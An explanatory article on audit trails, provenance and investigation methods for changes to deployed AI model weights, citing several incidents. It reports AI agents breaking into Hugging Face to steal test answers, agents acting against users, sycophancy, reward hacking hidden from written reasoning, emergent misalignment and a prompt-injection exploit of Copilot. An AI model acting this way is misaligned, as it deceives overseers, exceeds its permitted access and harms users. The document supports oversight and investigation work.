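# Audit Trails and Provenance Records for Changes to Deployed AI Model Weights

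## How deployed models are changed and what is usually written down

An AI model is deployed once people or other software rely on its answers, whether through a chatbot, a programming interface or a downloaded copy. Developers change most models after release. They train them further to fix faults or add skills, try to delete things the models should not have learned, combine models, and shrink them to save money. Any of these steps can alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways. A provenance record lists a model's parent models, its training data and the operations that produced it. An audit trail adds the dates, approvals and reasons for each change, so that someone outside the team can later work out what changed and who authorised it.

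### Weights, and how a model gets them

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it outputs for a given input. A simple spam filter might have only two. It multiplies the number of exclamation marks in a message by 0.8, multiplies the number of earlier messages from the same sender by −1.5, and adds the results. If the total is above zero, the message goes to the spam folder. A message with three exclamation marks from someone who has written once before scores 0.8 × 3 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.9, so the filter blocks it. If the first weight is lowered to 0.4, the same message scores −0.3 and reaches the inbox. No one can tell from the number 0.4 who set it or why. A large language model has billions of weights, and an engineer could interpret hardly any of them this easily.

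Training sets these numbers by adjusting the strength of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Most developers publish little about the stages of training. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, along with the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), a second of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and a third that taught the model to handle long documents. These stages produced a base model, which has been trained on a great deal of text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

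In post-training, which came next, the team trained the base model first on example answers, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better (direct preference optimisation), and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that included ones with checkable answers. This took about nine days for the larger Olmo 3 model, compared with 47 for the earlier phases, but short stages can still change a model's behaviour substantially. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, going along with the user when it should not, more than doubled after the preference stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Pairs that set a large model's answers against those of a much smaller one produced more sycophancy than pairs graded by a GPT model. A record reading only "preference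 training, 7B model" would therefore have omitted the likely cause of the increase, which was how the pairs were made.

### The kinds of modification

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Training on examples shifts the weights towards reproducing them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can also fine-tune with less compute by training an adapter, a small set of added weights such as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), while the original weights stay fixed. In the spam filter, an adapter would be a separate file containing the correction −0.4. Loading this file changes how the filter behaves but leaves the original file unchanged.

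A model edit is a direct, calculated change to a few weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour, such as who currently holds an office. Unlearning is a procedure meant to remove the influence of particular training data or knowledge, such as someone's private details. Only testing can show whether either operation had the intended effect.

A merge is a new model made by arithmetic on the weights of two or more others. The simplest kind is an average, so two models with first weights of 0.8 and 0.4 merge into one with a first weight of 0.6. Hobbyists often merge models, and so do laboratories during ordinary training. The Olmo 3 team ran the second phase of training for its larger model twice in parallel and merged the results. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model is cheaper to run. A weight of 0.8137 might become 0.8, and rounding billions of weights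 can change some of the model's answers.

Distillation also complicates a model's lineage. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so the student learns to behave like the teacher without containing any of its weights.

In practice, a model can go through several of these operations in succession. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were derived from others among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were derived from it directly, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantisation. Such records depend on what uploaders chose to declare, and early steps are easily lost. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes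 a model history that appeared to be a merge followed by pruning (the removal of some weights). After the missing labels were inferred, the history became a merge, a fine-tune, a second merge and then the pruning.

### What surrounds the weights

Users interact with a model's weights only as part of a larger system. A chatbot's operator places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. Software may search a retrieval store, a collection of documents, and paste relevant passages into the model's input. Decoding settings govern how the system picks each next token from the probabilities the model computes; at a higher "temperature" it picks unlikely tokens more often. Routing software decides which of several models answers a request, and filters may block a question or an answer. All of these are configuration. In the spam filter example, changing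 the system prompt would correspond to changing the inputs 3 and 1, which changes the score even though the weights 0.8 and −1.5 stay the same.

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, supplied a well-known example in May 2025. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that the person was an xAI employee. The change had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised extra checks, a monitoring team working around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

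Nothing in that account points to a change in the weights. If it is complete, comparing Grok's weights from before and after 14 May would have shown no difference. The statement is also thin as a change record. xAI gave the time and place of the change and said that it breached policy, but did not publish the altered text, name the person who altered it or explain how the change got past review.

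A public prompt repository is weak evidence of what was actually running if staff must remember to update it. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", NDTV reported. The company quoted some of the instructions at fault, but Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the quoted lines was missing from the entire history of xAI's published prompts, which staff were updating by hand.

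Configuration changes can also be hard to recognise, both for users and for the developer. For six weeks in early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three overlapping product changes, which reached different shares of users on different schedules and did not affect the model's weights. One was a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added on 16 April and withdrew four days later because it had reduced code quality. Anthropic's engineers began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal user feedback.

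Weights can also change while a model's name stays the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. Someone who saved every prompt and setting from a conversation, but recorded only that name for the model, would not know which weights produced the answers. Reconstructing the conversation therefore requires both the exact weights and the exact configuration in use at the time.

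### Cards, trackers and registries

The best-known document about a model is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019 as a short, standard statement of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. Datasheets, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describe what is in a dataset, where it came from and what it is suited to. Hugging Face later built model cards into its site, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found one for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models there. The cards seldom disclose which other models shaped the one they describe, for example through distillation or machine-generated training data. A firm that adopts such a model cannot tell whether its way of refusing requests is the developer's own work or came from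 a teacher model.

Cards also get worse as changes accumulate. Laufer and his co-authors found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The structured fields are often blank too. Of 1.92 million Hugging Face models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some of the others have no base model to name because their developers trained them from scratch, so the first figure somewhat overstates the gap. But as *modelDNA* (2026) points out, the base-model field is optional and nobody verifies it, so even a completed entry is only the uploader's claim.

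Companies that sell access to large models publish system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages and cover the safety tests a system went through before release, but it is difficult to tie a card to a particular set of weights. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its programming interface offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not specify which dated version was tested. Anthropic comes closer, stating that it ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released version. Even so, Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model now in use is the one described in the card. Eight of the nine keep public release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety. The study covers public disclosure, and the companies may hold much better records internally.

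A deeper limitation is that each card describes one release. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) complains that major capability updates, training adjustments and safety interventions rarely prompt revisions to the documentation. A reader with the cards for two successive versions has to guess what happened in between.

Engineers do keep more detailed records for their own use. An experiment tracker is software that automatically logs each training run: the settings, the data and code versions, and the scores. A model registry is a catalogue of the finished versions, usually with a note of which one is in service. Together, these records can often show what the team did. But Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that such tools serve developers' needs and often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions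 and why. A tracker entry might show that a run used version 14 of a dataset and scored 91% on a test, while the safety reviewer's decision to approve only a two-week pilot would be in an email, if anyone recorded it at all.

### Hashes, signatures, lineage and audit trails

One simple tool for better records is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight virtually always gives a different one. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each deployed version with a hash, so an evaluator who records it can later check whether a complaint concerns the version they tested. Comparing hashes shows whether two files differ, but not how they differ or whether the difference matters.

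A digital signature links a file or statement to whoever vouches for it. The signer produces the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the content and that it has not changed since. A signature does not protect against a signer who lies or is mistaken.

A model's lineage is the chain of parent models and modifications that produced it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software on them. Only about 30% of each group traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, so this figure is rough.

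Ojewale et al. define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the decisions behind them. Approvals and exceptions go into the same log as training runs and deployments, each with a named owner and a stated reason. In the Grok incident, such a log would have recorded the old and new prompt text and the account that made the change, and shown that the change had no approval.

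### Who needs the records

Regulators need such records to check that a developer kept to its obligations after release as well as before. Courts need them to settle narrower questions, such as whether a model has stored protected works, which is largely what is disputed in several copyright cases, including one that the German music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. Firms that build on someone else's model need them when their own customers complain. Ojewale and his colleagues imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant, a fine-tuned version of a supplier's model, steers a customer towards an unsuitable loan. To find out what went wrong, the bank has to know which model version, prompts and settings were in use that day, and whether anyone had authorised a late fix.

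Incident investigators need the widest range of records. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) list many items for investigators to look for, including the final model and the base model it came from, training checkpoints and settings, version histories, and deployment configurations. They advise searching every stage of a system's life, wherever the fault seems to lie. They also warn that an investigator can rarely determine from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property on purpose or it emerged by accident in training. Evidence of intent therefore has to come from what people wrote down when they made the change.

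## How a behaviour is traced back to a change

Investigators usually begin with outputs that drew complaints. They find out how often the behaviour occurs, and in which versions and settings, then guess which change produced it and test the guess. These steps depend on material the developer saved beforehand. Investigators cannot test a deleted checkpoint, and they cannot tell what the training rewarded from training outputs stored without their scores.

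Sometimes the cause lies outside the weights. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes testers who put malicious instructions in an email. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, took in the email and revealed sensitive user information. The paper treats this as an exploit of the agent's context, so an investigator would first want the record of the text the assistant had been given. In the cases below, a developer traced the behaviour to training.

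### The goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) is the fullest public account of such an investigation. It explains a fairly harmless fault: OpenAI's models had come to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures too often in their metaphors. No test score had dropped and no training metric had jumped, so no change was an obvious cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

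OpenAI needed ChatGPT responses, or at least word counts, from both before and after the launch to calculate those figures. The percentages are relative, and the company did not publish the starting rate. A rise of 175% could mean going from 4 mentions in 10,000 responses to 11, or from 4 in a million to 11. OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time. It also says that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, but checking this would require older logs.

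The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by the "personality" that users had selected. One option, Nerdy, used a system prompt with instructions to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI points out that an internet fashion would have spread more evenly. This analysis relied on the personality setting stored with each response. Without it, analysts would have seen only a modest rise in the average.

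The Nerdy prompt explained some of the whimsy, but mentions of the creatures also seemed to grow from one model release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was contributing. In reinforcement learning, several reward signals may score each answer. The company used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

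This comparison required the answers generated during training, each linked to its task and to the score from each reward signal. If OpenAI had kept only the total scores, the Nerdy reward's preference would have been mixed up with everything else the training encouraged. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive and does not measure the size of that difference. The comparison alone also does not show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or the playful answers in which they tended to appear.

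Goblins also turned up for users who had never chosen Nerdy, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why, the team tracked mentions over the course of training, with and without that prompt, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. With invented figures, for example, mentions might have tripled from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it. Some other cause acting on both could have produced the same growth, but together with the reward audit, this evidence makes transfer the most likely explanation. The comparison required outputs from successive points in training, both with and without the prompt.

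The habit then spread to GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so a tic that training has rewarded can enter the examples and become even more common. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

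The record here was the fine-tuning dataset, kept as searchable text. A list of dataset names would not have been enough. OpenAI does not report how many of the creature examples came from earlier models' answers, so this is the least well supported step in the account. The company could have counted them if each example had been labelled with the model that wrote it.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. GPT-5.5 was too far along for those changes, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex to suppress the goblins, and published a command that removes the instruction. Someone who tests GPT-5.5 through Codex with the instruction in place is therefore testing the weights and the instruction together. The change record for such an instruction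 should say which fault in the weights it covers, because the fault can return if somebody later deletes the instruction while tidying up the prompt.

### Two cases with harder evidence to read

A developer can know which update introduced a fault without knowing which part of the update caused it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

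OpenAI could do this because it still had the old weights. Keeping both versions also lets an investigator ask each the same questions, with the same system prompt, to check whether the update caused the behaviour. User conversations from those days are weaker evidence because the prompt changed on Sunday and the weights changed over the following two days.

Finding the cause within the update was harder. OpenAI first said, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account three days later described several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and others meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

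Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals score the flattering answer higher, one by 0.15 and the other by 0.10. If either new signal is added alone, the frank answer still scores higher overall, by 0.05 or 0.10. If both are added, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.05. Testing each change separately would not reveal this, so the record has to include every reward signal in the final run and how heavily each one counted.

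OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched anyway, a decision it later called wrong. An investigator can write a sycophancy test afterwards and run it on the saved versions, but cannot recover the testers' doubts or the reasons for overriding them unless someone wrote them down.

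Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators read it for signs of what the model was doing. In Google's case, training had made this evidence less reliable. Google analysed a training run that had put direct pressure on the written reasoning, and looked at what happened to reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

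The run was small and was not part of any production model. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

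If we take the 26% as a rough measure of the rise in hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted hacking terms would have seen a large improvement even though the model was hacking more often.

Google could compare this with a similar run made after it had hidden the model's thoughts. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. A developer can make such a comparison only if it has recorded which parts of an output each reward or penalty applied to. A settings file that contained only "shortcut penalty: on" would be the same for a run that penalised the final answer and one that also penalised the reasoning. An investigator who did not know the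 difference might take the absence of talk about hacking in the second model's reasoning as a sign of good behaviour.

### Searching the checkpoints

When a long training run is the suspected cause, saved checkpoints can narrow down when the behaviour appeared. Suppose a developer has 64 checkpoints, and the behaviour is present in the last one but was absent before the run. The investigator tests checkpoint 32. If the behaviour is present, the first checkpoint to show it is among 1 to 32; if not, it is among 33 to 64. Each further test, at the middle of the remaining range, halves the range again, so six tests are enough to find the checkpoint, because 2⁶ = 64. A thousand checkpoints would need about ten. Programmers use the same method to find the edit that broke a piece of software.

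Each test involves many prompts because most behaviours appear only some of the time. If a model does something in 1% of its answers, an investigator needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Six tests of that size use 1,800 answers, while testing all 64 checkpoints would use 19,200.

Halving relies on the behaviour being absent up to some point and present ever after. A gradual change breaks that assumption. Suppose the rate climbs steadily by 0.1 percentage points per checkpoint, reaching 6.4% at the end. An investigator who counts the behaviour as present above 1% will settle around checkpoint 10, and one who uses 3% will settle around checkpoint 30, although the rate rose no faster at those checkpoints than at any other. The method also fails when a behaviour disappears and returns, for example because safety training suppresses it for a while. The search may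 then find its second appearance and miss the first.

In these situations it is better to test checkpoints at regular intervals and plot the rate, as OpenAI did with the goblins. The investigator can then compare the curve with the dates on which the developer changed the data, rewards or settings. Even a few well-chosen checkpoints can help. The makers of Olmo 3 published a checkpoint for every stage, so the study of its sycophancy could locate the increase in the preference stage without access to the developer's systems.

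Some changes are abrupt. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on narrow sets of harmful advice, and the models began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They found that the direction of the learned weights shifted suddenly during training, with a corresponding shift in behaviour. Halving would suit a case like that, provided the developer had saved checkpoints close enough together.

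Even a successful search leaves many training examples to examine. If a developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and each step uses 512 examples, the model sees 512,000 examples between one checkpoint and the next. To identify those examples, the investigator needs to know the order of the training data as well as its contents.

Which checkpoints a developer keeps matters as much as how many. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because those incidents arose much earlier in development. A developer that archives only released versions would have no checkpoints from that period to give an investigator.

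### Comparing the internals of two versions

Investigators can also compare the model's internals before and after a change, which researchers call model diffing. The crudest version subtracts one set of weights from the other. This shows which parts of the model changed and by how much, but a typical fine-tune changes a great many weights slightly, so the list of differences is hard for a person to interpret.

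Comparing activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a text, is usually more informative. The investigator runs many texts through both the original and fine-tuned versions, subtracts the original's activations from the fine-tuned version's at the same point in each, and averages the differences. The average gives a direction in which fine-tuning has shifted the activations. To test whether this direction affects behaviour, the investigator adds it to the original model's activations. If the original then starts to behave like the fine-tuned version, the investigator has found part of the mechanism.

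*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, using the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text resembling the fine-tuning data. An investigator might use this method to learn the subject of a fine-tune whose data is missing. However, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. Production updates often combine many kinds of data, so the method will probably reveal less about them.

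A more detailed comparison first breaks the activations down into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable subjects or styles. OpenAI researchers used this approach in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) to investigate why models they had fine-tuned on bad advice in narrow areas then behaved badly in general. They compared features before and after fine-tuning and found several associated with undesirable characters. The one they called a "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. Strengthening it in the original model produced bad answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them.

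Results like these describe what changed inside the model, which explains more than a date does. They do not identify who or what made the change, and different datasets can strengthen the same feature. The results can also be wrong. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that one common way of extracting features labelled some as unique to the fine-tuned model when the original had them too.

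The developer can make any of these comparisons only if it kept the weights from immediately before the change. A compressed copy is a poor substitute because rounding adds differences that the change did not cause. If the weights were changed several times between the two saved versions, the comparison shows only the combined effect.

### Attributing a behaviour to training data

Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much a particular training example contributed to a particular output. In principle, one could delete the example, retrain the model and see what changed, then repeat this for every other example. That is hopeless for a large dataset. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The formula is:

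I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the output under investigation, such as an answer about a goblin. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, so a lower loss on q means the model is more likely to produce it. ∇L(z) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the loss on z would change if that weight moved slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the slopes for one example into the change that example would produce in the weights. The superscript T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results are added up.

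The result, I, is the rate at which the loss on q changes as z gets more emphasis in training. If this rate is negative, z made the output more likely. Deleting z from a training set of n examples should change the loss on q by about −I/n.

The arithmetic is easy to check for a model with a single weight, w, that always predicts the number w. Suppose its 100 training examples are numbers with an average of 3, and the loss on a number y is ½(w − y)². Training sets w to 3, and H is 1. The slope of the loss is w − y, which is 3 − 6 = −3 for a training example of 6 and 3 − 5 = −2 for the output of interest, 5. The influence is −(−2) × 1 × (−3) = −6, so the formula predicts that deleting the 6 will raise the loss on 5 by 6/100 = 0.06. Retraining without the 6 gives w = 294/99, or about 2.97, and raises the loss on 5 from 2.000 to 2.061, which is very close to the predicted increase.

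For a large language model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers have to approximate it, and they also need the slopes for every training example they want to consider. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that deleting an example moves the weights only slightly, and neither assumption is safe for a real model. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

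The approximations are nevertheless good enough to use on large models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In the larger models, the texts that most influenced an output tended to be related to it by theme, while smaller models depended more on shared wording. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 160 billion tokens of training text for an 8-billion-weight model. Ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, but their influence method was better at finding those that affected whether the model got the fact right. An investigator tracing the source of a model's claim should therefore be wary of stopping at a passage that states the same claim.

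Text search takes much less compute, though, and is sometimes sufficient. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an Olmo model's answer and its trillions of training tokens within seconds. OpenAI's search for creature words was similar, and it worked because a word like "goblin" is easy to find. Sycophancy has no such keyword, so an investigator looking for its source would need a classifier or an influence estimate.

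Attribution is also harder in reinforcement learning because the influence formula starts from a fixed set of examples, while the model writes its own examples based on what it learned from earlier rewards. Removing one reward signal would therefore change all the later answers. In the goblin case, saved answers with itemised scores led directly to the Nerdy reward. Influence functions might have picked out examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but they would not have led directly to that reward.

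### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct test of a suspected cause is to repeat the training without it, which researchers call an ablation. If a model trained on the full data shows a behaviour in 6% of its answers and one trained without a particular dataset shows it in 1%, the dataset probably contributes to the behaviour. Two runs can also differ by chance, because training involves random choices such as the order of examples, so a careful investigator trains each version several times.

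Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used comparisons of this sort in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers next changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. A model trained on that version did not develop the broader problem, although the code was just as insecure. The insecure code alone therefore could not explain the behaviour, and its apparent purpose in the conversation seems to have mattered. A change record describing the data only as "6,000 coding examples" would have omitted that purpose.

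Investigators can also run an ablation from the start of training, though this costs more. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering material related to biological weapons out of the data for some of them. The models trained on filtered data showed much less knowledge of the subject and performed about as well on unrelated tasks. They could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so an investigator who found it in a model's output would have to check the input as well as the training data.

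Saved checkpoints make ablations faster. A team testing a suspect dataset in the post-training of the larger Olmo 3 model could restart from the saved base model, which would take about nine days instead of 56. The team would need the original code, settings and data, and preferably the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. For a large commercial model even this may cost too much, so investigators may have to use a smaller model and hope that it reacts the same way.

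Removing one thing at a time can also give the wrong answer. If two datasets each teach the same behaviour, it will remain when either one is removed, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. The GPT-4o update had the opposite problem, since changes that looked beneficial individually apparently did harm in combination. Because each change can be present or absent, testing every combination takes eight runs for three changes and 1,024 for ten. OpenAI says that its updates often combine many minor adjustments, so nobody is likely to test every combination. An investigator can at least use records of the developer's earlier tests to see which combinations have already been tested.

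### What METR asked to see

On 28 July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which proposes questions for investigations of serious incidents. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Two months earlier METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it had reason to think the problem was not limited to one company.

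The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's first group of questions concerns what happened, including which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. METR also wants investigators to trace how an agent's reasoning developed, and to determine whether it tried to deceive people, whether it colluded with other copies, and whether it would have done something worse in different circumstances. Investigators cannot answer the last question from logs alone, because it concerns events that did not occur, so they have to run the model again.

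METR's remaining questions deal with the root cause:

- Can investigators trace the misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that reinforced it?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably address the cause?

The Decoder reports that, to answer these questions, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to have complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked, and to be able to interview staff. METR also asks for permission to run classifiers over the training data. These would be models instructed to flag anything resembling the incident, so that researchers could count how often similar behaviour came up during training. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests ablations.

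These requests imply fairly directly what a developer has to keep. Running the models requires their exact weights, including those of unreleased internal models. Finding out whether a behaviour emerged suddenly requires checkpoints from throughout training. A classifier can count past misbehaviour only if the developer has stored the model's training attempts in full, and it will be of little use for finding what encouraged the behaviour unless the developer has stored the scores too. The proposal is stronger on diagnosis than on speed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a brief one that METR carried out itself.

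METR is right to include interviews on its list, because even a complete audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail records which version and settings were in use and who approved them, but the bank still has to analyse its logs and talk to staff to work out why the customer got that advice. Likewise, a trail at OpenAI could have shown that the Nerdy reward came before the increase in goblins, but so did every other change made in the same period, so the comparison of scored answers was needed to single out the reward.

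## Establishing which weights were running

An investigator who receives a checkpoint from a developer needs to know whether it produced the answers under investigation. A name such as "assistant-v4-final" is poor evidence because anyone can rename a file. A signed hash identifies the file much more reliably. Showing that servers were using that file on a particular afternoon is harder and depends mostly on what the operator logged at the time.

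### Signing a model

Besides its weights, which may fill many files, a model usually has a configuration file that describes its structure and a tokenizer that divides text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that gives the whole set one checkable identity. A signing program hashes each file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It signs the manifest with a secret key and saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file. The developer publishes that file alongside the model without changing the model's own files.

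Suppose a developer distributes the two-weight spam filter as three files, and someone later changes its first weight from 0.8 to 0.4. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters, whereas a real hash in the common SHA-256 format has 64.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | b83f |
| Configuration | 52ab | 52ab |
| Tokenizer | e09d | e09d |

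A recipient's software first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the three files again and compares the results with the manifest. The weights no longer match, so the check fails. If the intruder edited the manifest to read b83f, the signature would no longer match the manifest. Signing a new manifest with a different key would also fail, provided the recipient checks whose signature it is. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on one of IBM's Granite models, where verification fails with a signature mismatch after someone deletes the configuration file from the signed copy.

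Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing them together because, as Red Hat points out, users could mix signed files from different versions and every file would pass. Keeping a separate hash for each file is still useful. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), it lets a computer hash many files at once and lets users check only the files they need.

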